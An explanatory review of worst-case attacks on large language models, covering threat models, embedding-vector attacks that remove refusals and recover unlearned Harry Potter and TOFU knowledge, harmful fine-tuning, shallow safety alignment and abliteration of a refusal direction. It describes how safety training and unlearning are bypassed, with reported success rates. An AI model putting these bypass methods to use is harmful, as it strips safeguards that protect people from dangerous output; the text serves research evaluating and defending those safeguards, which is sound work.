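# Worst-case attacks on large language models: undoing safety training, recovering unlearned knowledge and extracting training data

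## What an attacker can reach, and what the worst case means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the program predicts well what comes next. Developers usually train the model further to refuse dangerous requests, and some then try to delete particular knowledge or data from it. Researchers who study worst-case attacks want to know how much of this protection remains when an attacker can do more than type a clever question. The attacker might change the weights, give the model inputs that can't be typed, compare two versions of it, or ask it the same thing thousands of times. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Some of the attacks also work on production models, which people can reach only through a provider's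 service and its safeguards.

### From text to answer

A tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers stored in a table. The vocabulary is finite but the space of possible vectors is continuous, so almost all vectors match no token. Chatbot users can only send text, so they can't enter these vectors, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can, as Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) did in *Soft Prompt Threats*.

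The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text and produces a new set of vectors, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 92% and spread the rest over other tokens. A sampling step picks one token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one. With random draws, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on another.

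A model's weights come mostly from pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare. Safety fine-tuning then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In its most common form, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

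Safety fine-tuning is a small intervention compared with pretraining, and it mainly changes a model's behaviour. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. A model that declines to explain a procedure may therefore still contain the explanation in its weights.

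Memorisation is the encoding of specific training text in a model's weights, and extraction means making the model output that text verbatim or nearly so. Unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen data or knowledge. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the data whose effect should be kept is called the retain set. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the forget set. Because that can take as much computation as the original training, most methods adjust the existing weights instead, and it is then unclear whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. A relearning attack tests this by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model to see whether the removed knowledge comes back.

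### Six kinds of access

How far an attacker gets depends first on what they can touch.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read answers | Anyone with an account at a chatbot or a programming interface |
| Output probabilities | Also see how likely the model rated candidate tokens | Customers of services that return these numbers |
| Fine-tuning service | Upload examples on which the provider trains a private copy | Customers of providers that sell this |
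| Full weights | Inspect and change every part of the model, and run it without filters | Anyone, for an open-weight model; otherwise the developer's staff, or a thief |
| Two versions of one model | Compare it before and after an update or a deletion | Anyone who kept an old download, or recorded old answers |
| Influence over training | Add, alter or withdraw training data | Data suppliers, authors of web pages, upstream developers, people who can demand deletion |

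Bengio and colleagues give examples for several levels of access, as of February 2026: Anthropic's Claude 4 for text through a programming interface, OpenAI's GPT-5 for a fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 for downloadable weights. They also note that closed weights could be stolen, though nobody had publicly confirmed a case by December 2025.

An attacker's reach grows most with access to the full weights. A provider that sells fine-tuning can still inspect the uploaded data and filter the resulting model's output, although several papers that Casper and colleagues cite describe attacks that undid safeguards through such services. The provider can do neither once the weights are on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can then fine-tune the model, prune parts of it, merge it with another model or edit its activations while it runs. These are all tampering attacks,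 which change a model's weights or internal activations and not just its prompt. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives tampering of a stated strength.

The last two rows of the table do not continue the ladder. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what an attacker knows from what the attacker can alter, which helps explain these rows. A person with two versions of a model knows what changed between them, which neither version reveals alone, and may have needed only text access to learn it. The author of a web page that ends up in a training set has altered the model, perhaps without seeing its weights or sending it a prompt. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands before they reach a user, which gives a single contributor more chances to plant a hidden behaviour.

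### The maximum over a set of attacks

Access is one part of a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, access and resources. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits can always succeed, for example by flipping bits in the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also counts computing effort as part of an attacker's capability.

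Researchers may measure an attacker's effort in queries, altered tokens, fine-tuning steps, hours or money, and the choice of unit can make a defence look stronger than it is. For example, withstanding thousands of fine-tuning steps sounds impressive, but Casper and colleagues note that such a run may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

With those pieces the worst case has a short definition. Let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, c(a) the cost of an attack a, B the budget, and H(a) the harm that results when someone carries out a against the model. Then the worst-case risk is

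W(A, B) = max H(a), taken over every a in A with c(a) ≤ B.

(Where no single attack reaches the highest value, mathematicians write a supremum instead of a maximum. Nothing below depends on it.)

Ordinary testing estimates the average harm over typical inputs, which can be far lower than the worst case. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure and will probably report that the system never fails, but an adversary doesn't choose inputs at random and may still find one that makes it fail.

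Nobody can compute W for a large language model, because nobody can try every attack. In an invented example, a developer measures harm by the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the unwanted output, over 100 dangerous requests. The threat model allows four prompting methods, which would succeed on 2, 10, 35 and 1 of the requests, though the developer doesn't know this. The tester has time for only the first two and reports 10%. The worst case is at least 10%, but the true maximum is 35%, and more failed attempts with weaker methods would not have revealed it. Each attack found gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

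Now suppose the attacker can also change the weights, and that this adds two attacks, one that succeeds on 5 requests and one that succeeds on 90. The maximum rises to 90%. If it added only the weaker attack, the maximum would stay at 35%, because an attacker who can edit weights can still use the earlier prompt. Widening the set of attacks can raise the maximum but cannot lower it, since the larger set still contains every attack in the smaller one. The same is true of increasing the attacker's budget.

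That argument assumes that the harm measure and the system under attack stay the same. A production model behind a filter is a different system from the same weights downloaded without the filter, and a prompt that works on one may fail on the other.

Experience with image classifiers shows how far measured risk can fall below the true risk. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-tested published defences against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. One defence had kept 75% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, but kept less than 10% against a stronger search. Another fell from 75% to zero on a larger image collection. These defences had made bad inputs hard to find without making them rare. The paper calls this obscurity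 and defines it as the true risk minus the risk that a given attack measures. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacks, stayed close to its original 47%. It had scored below both of the other defences in the first evaluation, so those scores could not have shown which defence was sound.

Those tests improved the search within a fixed set of allowed attacks. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) considers the case where the set itself is too small. Researchers normally allow only tiny changes to each pixel, although many larger changes would also leave the picture looking the same to a person. The paper constructs a classifier whose measured risk is 0, the best possible, when only tiny changes are allowed, but 1, the worst possible, when these larger changes are allowed too.

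For language models, we have only lower bounds on the worst case, though a proof could in principle supply an upper bound. Some methods can certify that no attack within a given distance succeeds against a small network. Bengio and colleagues report that such proofs do not yet scale to large models and that they assume the test setting matches the real one.

### Deciding what counts as harm

It is easy to check whether an image classifier has mistaken a cat for a lorry, because the test set contains the correct label. The attacker is also held to a numerical limit, for instance a change of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 in any pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that neither holds for language models. Any input might produce harmful output, so researchers almost never limit the input. Whether free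 text is harmful is a judgement on which reasonable people differ and non-experts do badly. Most readers, for example, cannot tell whether a page of plausible chemistry would work.

Some successful attacks also give the attacker nothing new. If a user supplies a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful by any naive measure, but the user already had the passage.

Because human graders are slow, researchers commonly use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues list ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is useless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the target, so that a harmful output passes as harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge will get a near-perfect score simply because the two models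 make similar judgments.

A successful attack sets a floor on the worst case only if the success was real. A lenient judge inflates H, so the reported figure may be higher than the true maximum. Careful studies therefore also measure utility, a model's general ability, to check that an attack or a defence has not ruined it. A model that answers every request with gibberish has technically stopped refusing, and one that refuses everything is safe but useless. An attacker who wants one dangerous answer from a language model can still get it while damaging the model's other abilities, whereas fine-tuning an image classifier until it fails would be pointless.

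Extraction can also be hard to score, though it looks easier because the output can be compared with an original. Rando and colleagues point out that training collections can span much of the internet and contain the same content many times, and that developers rarely publish what is in them. It can therefore be hard to say what a "data point" is or whether the model was trained on it.

### The enemy knows the system

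In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Security engineers have followed Kerckhoffs's principle ever since, because designs leak and a defence that relies on going unexamined will fail without warning when someone examines it.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by asking testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defence. They let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The weights of a leading model are a poor secret by that standard because replacing them means training another model, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Schwinn and colleagues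 also conclude that information a model has really unlearned should stay unrecoverable over many attempts, whereas most evaluations had asked only a single question.

A provider may object that its customers never see the weights. Carlini and colleagues would partly agree, since they hold that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. Rando and colleagues also record the view that layers of imperfect safeguards, each making harm less likely, may be secure enough. That is a fair reply for a production model, but not for an open-weight one, where the attacker has full access. The stricter test is still useful for production models, because robustness against someone who knows everything implies robustness against someone who knows less, but not the reverse. There is also evidence from Llama 3 models that results under tampering help predict how a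 model will fare against prompt-based attacks.

### Why prompts had most of the attention

Most published attacks on language models have been jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Schwinn and colleagues explain that the best-known systems, such as ChatGPT, accepted only text, so researchers worked on text attacks, which they could find on open models and try directly on closed ones. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues called threats specific to open models "largely underexplored".

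Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten leading families of open language models released in 2025, choosing the most-downloaded family from each of ten organisations. Six reports mentioned curating training data for safety, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tampering tests done before its release. The researchers note that developers may have taken measures they didn't report, but outsiders can't check those measures.

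They attribute this partly to incentives and partly to cost. A company gains little from expensive work on a safeguard that enough fine-tuning will remove anyway, and some developers' licence terms discourage outside testers. Fine-tuning attacks can also vary in data, length and training algorithm. A defence that holds against one combination may fail against another, and no one can afford to test them all. Pruning, merging and other kinds of tampering have been studied even less than fine-tuning, so the published lower bounds for open-weight models are probably well below the true worst case.

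In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly open-weight models can be safeguarded and monitored. They note that users can strip out filtering code and undo safety fine-tuning, and that a developer can neither recall released weights nor make anyone install a corrected version. They think unlearning can make a model substantially safer, but say that making it hold up against harmful fine-tuning has so far proved difficult. They report that major developers are starting to adopt tamper-resistance techniques, citing gpt-oss as an example, but list whether these techniques work against real attackers as an evidence gap. They also estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, which leaves little time to find out.

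## Attacks on the input embeddings of open models

Schwinn and colleagues built an attack from input vectors that match no token, and used it to try to undo safety fine-tuning, recover unlearned knowledge and extract training data. They presented the results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The success rates are out of date because the models they attacked date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still use the attack to test newer defences and still disagree about what a successful attack proves.

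### Searching among vectors that match no word

The attacker types a request and adds a few extra vectors after it. The attack changes only these vectors, not the model's weights. For each number in the vectors, it calculates whether a small increase would bring the model closer to giving the reply the attacker wants. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that does so, and repeats. The calculation runs backwards through the whole network, so the attacker needs the weights.

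Text attacks have to swap one token for another and test the result, which takes far longer than adjusting the embedding vectors in small steps. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far the vectors could move because they wanted to see the worst case.

The attacker usually doesn't have the harmful answer, so the search aims for something simpler: an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help. A reply that begins by agreeing usually goes on to answer. Write x for the embeddings of the request, e for the free vectors and y for the chosen opening. The attack looks for

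min L(F(x ‖ e), y), taken over every possible e,

where ‖ places one sequence after another, F gives the model's predicted probabilities and L is the cross-entropy loss. For a whole phrase, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the phrase. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the loss is about 9.2. If the attack raises the probability to one half, the loss falls to about 0.7.

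An individual attack solves this problem for one request and starts again for the next. A universal attack looks for a single set of vectors that lowers the average loss over N requests:

min (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ ‖ e), yᵢ), taken over every possible e.

An attacker needs only one search to find the vectors for a universal attack, and they may then work on requests that the search didn't use. Researchers can also use a universal attack to check whether an answer came from the vectors. If the vectors elicit a correct answer to a question that the search didn't use, the answer can't have come from them.

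For the unlearning tests, Schwinn and colleagues also applied the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to every earlier layer and read off the most probable token. They always continued the text with the last layer's token. If unlearning had only suppressed an answer near the end of the network, the answer might still appear in an earlier layer. In the 32-layer model they examined, the first 16 layers produced no correct answers and the last layer produced the most.

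### Success in any of 20 attempts

To test unlearning over many attempts, Schwinn and colleagues proposed the cumulative attack success rate, which counts a question as a success for the attacker if the right answer appears in at least one of several attempts. For n questions, let aᵢ be the correct answer to question i and Rᵢ the set of responses to it. Then

cumulative rate = (1/n) Σ δᵢ, where δᵢ is 1 if aᵢ appears in Rᵢ and 0 otherwise.

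In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a model four questions 20 times each, and the model answers them correctly 0, 1, 3 and 20 times. A tester who asked each question once would expect a success rate of 30% (24 out of 80). The cumulative rate is 75%, because the model answered three of the four questions correctly at least once, and more attempts can raise this rate but not lower it.

The "attempts" in this paper are outputs taken at even intervals during a single search, not separate attacks. The main text lists 20 attempts for every experiment, but an appendix describes checking the output after each of 100 steps in the unlearning tests.

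The measure also assumes that the attacker can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. This is easy when 19 outputs are refusals, but much harder when each output contains a different person's name.

### Refusals on chat models

The safety tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with its own judge model. Individual attacks reached a cumulative success rate of 100% on all five models in the main comparison: Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and two models that other researchers had hardened against attack. They also reached 100% on the much larger Llama 3 70B. An attack took just over a second on average, compared with between three and a half minutes and 37 minutes for the text attacks. One text attack also reached 100% on the three ordinary models, but it requires a hand-made template for each model, and none existed for the hardened models. The other three text attacks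 reached at most 34.5% on Llama 2 and 23.3% on the hardened models.

The hardened models came from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Circuit-breaker training teaches a model to disrupt its own activations when they start to resemble those behind harmful output. Training on ordinary examples at the same time preserves the model's other abilities. The method should therefore stop a harmful answer even after the model has agreed to give it, as happens in an embedding attack. In the paper's own tests, an embedding attack succeeded on only 15.7% of requests for one model and 9.6% for the other.

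In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised both figures to 100% with three simple changes. They found that the original attack depended heavily on one setting of its search. They also drew several outputs for each attack, so some of the rise came from counting more attempts. The models were unchanged, so their apparent robustness was largely what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. Schwinn and Geisler's attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so they conclude that circuit breakers aren't unusually weak. They consider embedding attacks unrealistically strong for judging proprietary models but useful as a sanity check.

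The universal attack also worked on new requests. After a search on half of HarmBench, the same vectors succeeded on 91.6% of the other half for Llama 2, 97.5% for the hardened Mistral and 96.25% for the hardened Llama 3. The attack succeeded more often on the hardened models than on Llama 2, but Schwinn and colleagues allowed 2,000 search steps against the hardened models and 200 against the others, so the figures don't show that hardening made models more vulnerable.

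For comparison, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful dialogues. After 50 steps, the success rate on the held-out requests was 88.8%. The universal attack matched that after 9 steps and reached 91.6% after 20, using less memory and no examples of harmful answers. The team concludes that embedding attacks need fewer computing resources than fine-tuning and succeed more often. The saving in resources is clear in this test, but the lead in success rate was only 2.8 percentage points over a single fine-tuning set-up, which a determined attacker might improve on.

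It is also unclear how useful the answers were. Schwinn and colleagues found that the attack lowered perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text, and they take this as a sign that the text stayed fluent. But repetitive text is also predictable, and some versions of the attack made the model repeat a single character. Scores from a toxicity classifier rose significantly for Llama 2 and Mistral under attack, but not for Vicuna. One sample output in the paper gives advice on fraud in reply to a question about getting away with murder. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether answers were correct, and that optimising for an agreeable opening might lead to more made-up content. The 100% therefore measures how often the attack overcame a refusal, as judged by another model, and the share of answers that would have helped a criminal could be much smaller.

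Production models accept only text, and replacing each optimised vector with the nearest real token destroyed the attack. However, the team could put Llama 2 under a universal attack and then ask it to write text jailbreaks for requests that were not used to optimise the attack. With 200 tries per request, this worked for 43.6% of the requests. Without the attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write jailbreaks, and the rate was 0%. The paper presents this as a hint that embedding attacks could help against proprietary models, but reports no test on one.

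### Why TamperBench found only mild harm

The same attack looked much weaker two years later in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that mostly tests attacks on the weights. Schwinn and Geisler's version of the attack produced "comparatively mild increases in harmfulness" in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some of these models belong to the same families on which the attack had succeeded 100% of the time in 2024.

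The two results are compatible, because the studies measured different things and gave the attack different budgets.

| | Schwinn and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of requests with a harmful output in any of 20 attempts | Average grade from 0 to 1 |
| What the grader looks for | Harmful or not | Compliance, detail and plausibility |
| Search steps | 200, or 2,000 for hardened models | 100 |
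| Fine-tuning used as a comparison | One set-up | Best of 40 trials for each model and attack |

The grades come from StrongREJECT, an evaluator designed to give little credit to answers that comply but contain nothing useful. Suppose a search on one request yields 19 refusals and one vague answer that StrongREJECT would grade 0.3. The cumulative measure counts this as a complete success. The graded measure gives 0.3 if the tester grades the vague answer and 0 if the tester grades a refusal. An attack can therefore score 100% on the cumulative measure and low on the graded one for the same outputs.

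For each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues searched over settings and reported the most harmful result that kept the model's general ability largely intact. They ran the embedding attack in only one set-up because each run took about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. Schwinn and Geisler had already found that the embedding attack is very sensitive to its settings, so a single set-up may well understate its strength.

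Schwinn and colleagues, by contrast, worked hardest on the embedding attack and tried only one fine-tuning method. Each group gave the top ranking to the kind of attack it had spent more effort on. Neither group compared the best versions of both kinds, so their rankings don't establish which is more dangerous.

The two papers disagree about which attack takes less compute, probably because Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a universal attack, which needs only one search for all requests. An individual attack needs a new search for every request, while a fine-tuned model can answer any number of them without further training. Fine-tuning is therefore better for an attacker who wants a model that always complies, though an attacker with only one question might prefer the embedding attack.

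Hossain and colleagues did not test how much of the gap each difference explains. Scoring the same outputs with both measures would show how much the scoring matters, and searching over the attack's settings would show how much the budget matters. Until someone runs both tests, the mild result is best read as a lower bound from one modest attempt.

### Training against disturbed activations

An obvious defense is to train the model on the kind of disturbance that the attack creates. In each round of latent adversarial training, the developer searches for a change to the model's activations that would make it comply with a harmful request, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. After many rounds, the model should refuse across a region around its normal activations, including activations that no text prompt produces. Schwinn and colleagues mention early work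 of this kind by Casper and colleagues, who reported that it improved robustness even to attacks that the training hadn't included.

Such training normally limits the size of the disturbance, since a large enough one would overwrite the request. The embedding attack has no such limit, so a model can be robust to every disturbance used in training and still fail against larger ones.

Other defences reshape the activations directly. Simko and colleagues proposed contrastive representation learning in 2025, partly as a defence against embedding attacks. It extends the circuit-breaker idea by pushing the activations for harmful prompts close together, so that the model can't distinguish them well enough to give a detailed answer. Hossain and colleagues tested their own version on Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut the success rate of a text attack from 15% to 5%. This is encouraging, but text attacks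 are easier to defend against than embedding attacks, as tests of the circuit-breaker models had already shown.

Resistance to disturbed activations also doesn't reliably protect a model against other kinds of tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B models defended with circuit breakers and with latent adversarial training. After malicious tampering, both refused about as rarely as the undefended model.

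### Harry Potter and the invented authors

To test unlearning, Schwinn and colleagues attacked *Who's Harry Potter*, a copy of Llama 2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books and released in 2023. The model answered "Sarah and Tom" when asked for Harry's two best friends, but under attack it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, along with agreeable openings that did not reveal the answers. The researchers checked the set by hand and counted a response as correct if it contained the right keyword.

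| Model and method | Correct answers | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, asked directly | 34.5% | 1 |
| Unlearned model, asked directly | 3.6% | 1 |
| Unlearned model, random sampling | 27.8% | 100 |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% | 20 or 100 |

Of the 55 questions, the unlearned model answered 2 correctly (3.6%) without the attack and 17 (30.9%) with it, while the original model answered 19 (34.5%). The rise from 2 to 17 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 17 and 19 means very little. The paper describes the attacked model as close to the original, but the original had only one try at each question and would probably have scored higher with as many attempts as the attacked model. When the researchers combined the embedding attack with random sampling, the unlearned model reached 38.2%, more than the original. It can hardly know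 more about Harry Potter than the model it came from, so the extra successes must come from the extra attempts.

Randomly sampling 100 answers per question, without any optimised vectors, recovered almost as much knowledge as the attack did. Someone who could only ask the model questions repeatedly could therefore recover much of the unlearned knowledge. Two older methods that read answers from the intermediate layers did far worse, at 7.2% and 9.0%.

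Keyword scoring is also lenient. One attacked response counts as a success because it correctly names Hogsmeade as the village near Hogwarts, even though it then places the village beside a made-up enchanted forest of the same name.

The universal attack scored 30.9% with one or five free vectors but only 25.5% with twenty. The best attack with twenty vectors should be at least as strong as the best with one, so the drop must come from the search. The researchers found that very large changes to the vectors coincided with garbled text and fewer correct answers. They conclude that the search was overfitting, improving the agreeable opening while making what followed worse. An attack with a better objective might therefore recover more.

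The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, which Maini and colleagues published in 2024. Because the authors don't exist, a model released earlier has no information about them until someone trains it on the answers. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the data and then used two methods to make it unlearn 1% of the data. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set badly. Gradient difference also trains it to keep predicting the retain set well.

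On ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share, the unlearned models' answers to direct questions scored 0.28 after gradient ascent and 0.26 after gradient difference. Under attack, the scores rose to between 0.49 and 0.54.

ROUGE-1 is a poor measure of whether a model has recovered facts. In a hypothetical example, the reference answer is "The author was born in Lisbon in 1950" and the response is "The author was born in Madrid in 1962". Six of the eight words match, so the score is 0.75, although the response gets both facts wrong. An attack could therefore raise the score considerably just by getting the model to answer in full sentences again. Ruling this out would require running the same attack on a copy of Llama 2 that had never seen the invented authors, and the paper gives no such comparison.

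### When the attack supplies the answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They optimised free vectors until the model produced a chosen answer, and counted how many vectors this took. If unlearning works, it should take more vectors to get the answer from an unlearned model than from one that still holds the knowledge.

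On TOFU, neither training nor unlearning made a detectable difference to the number of vectors needed. Llama 2 needed 3.07 vectors on average when it had never seen the invented authors, 2.95 after training on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after each of seven unlearning methods. The counts varied so much between questions that no pair of models differed significantly. Chen and colleagues then tried strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. One vector was enough to make the model produce 150 characters, and ten could make it produce more than 400.

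This is possible because each vector contains thousands of numbers, enough to encode a short text. Chen and colleagues compare the search to a very small fine-tuning run that teaches the model one answer. An attacker who does this already has the answer, so they learn nothing when the model outputs it. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that someone who roughly knows the removed text might be able to recover the rest.

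This is a serious objection to any audit that optimises for the answer itself. It has less force against Schwinn and colleagues, who optimised for an opening that left the answer out. When they ran the search on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions and tested the vectors on the rest, the success rate was still 28.6%. Those vectors could not have carried the answers to the other questions, so the knowledge must have come from the weights. Chen and colleagues provide further evidence, since they recovered everything from the same unlearned model by rephrasing the prompts by hand and using a chat format.

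Because the knowledge was so easy to recover, the Harry Potter result is limited evidence about unlearning in general. The attack exposed a weak method from 2023. Chen and colleagues don't consider *Who's Harry Potter* a good benchmark. Its creators never published a complete dataset, and the results change with the layout of the prompt. The evidence that knowledge survived is weaker for TOFU, because the scoring is loose and there is no comparison with an untrained model.

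### Continuing a book

In the last experiment, Schwinn and colleagues tried to extract text that nobody had attempted to remove from the model. They used 527 pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book to find universal vectors that helped Llama 3 8B predict the second sentence of a pair from the first. The prompt also told the model which book it was continuing. On 100 other pairs, the average ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22.

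A score of 0.22 means that the output shared roughly a fifth of its words with the real sentence, counting common words such as "the" and "said". An average this low is little evidence of verbatim or nearly verbatim text, although the score doubled and the paper calls the result extraction.

The search could also have raised the score without making the model recall memorised text. Unlike the other experiments, this one optimised for real sentences from the book, so the vectors may have steered the model towards the book's recurring names and style. Repeating the experiment with a similar book that Llama 3 had never seen would help to separate this effect from memorisation, but Schwinn and colleagues report no such test. They describe their results on training data as preliminary.

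## Removing refusals from 21 open models by changing their weights

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals very cheaply. They trained two chat models, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on small sets of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests, had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and counted the share that received a 5.

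Training on ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20, and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama 2. With 100 examples, Llama 2 reached 80%. The models had largely stopped refusing, even though none of the test requests appeared in the training examples.

Training on harmless data also weakened the models' safeguards. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. Either way, a company that adapts a model into a chatbot for schoolchildren could weaken its safeguards without noticing.

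Mixing refusals into the training data helped, but didn't fully restore the original model's refusals. With 100 safety examples alongside the 100 harmful ones, the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23%. A provider can require such a mixture only when it runs the fine-tuning itself, not when people download the weights. Such providers also screen customers' uploads, though their screening has proved incomplete.

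### Refusals in the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers tested how much these openings matter using base models, which have been pretrained but have had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, because text that begins with an apology usually goes on to decline. For Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1%. Safety training can therefore produce good scores by making a few opening words likely, while barely changing the rest of the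 model.

The team checked whether this had happened by comparing models with and without safety training, token by token, along harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities P is from another set Q:

D(P, Q) = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)], summed over every token w.

In an invented example, the safety-trained model begins with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the base model does the reverse. The divergence at the first token is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln (1/9), or about 1.76. If the two models give nearly the same probabilities 30 tokens into a harmful answer, the divergence there is close to 0. The real measurements were also much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

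Shallow alignment does little to stop a model from continuing a harmful answer once the answer has begun. As the researchers supplied more of the opening, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Training rarely covers this situation because people don't naturally write examples in which a reply starts to help and then refuses.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the first few tokens most. The attack success rate for Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

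If safety training fails because it is shallow, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and it often withstood common prompt and sampling attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment (2026)* reports a similar gain from another training method. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. The models were also harder to attack by supplying the opening of a reply.

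### One direction in the activations

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a second weakness by studying activations. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, which gave a vector pointing from harmless towards harmful.

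Any activation has a part along this vector and a part at right angles to it. In two dimensions, if the vector points along (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has 3 units in that direction, and removing them leaves (0, 4). Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so removing one changes little else.

When the researchers removed this part throughout the network, the models' refusals of 100 harmful instructions fell sharply. Adding the vector instead made the models refuse harmless instructions too. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. These results show that the direction helps cause refusals.

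An attacker can make the same change permanently in the weights, without any training or examples of harmful answers. This kind of edit, now known as abliteration, succeeded on 78% to 84.3% of HarmBench requests for Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. For Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on only 22.6% with the model's usual system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, but on 79.9% without it. HarmBench requires the system prompt, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can delete it, so the higher figure is the right one for an open-weight model.

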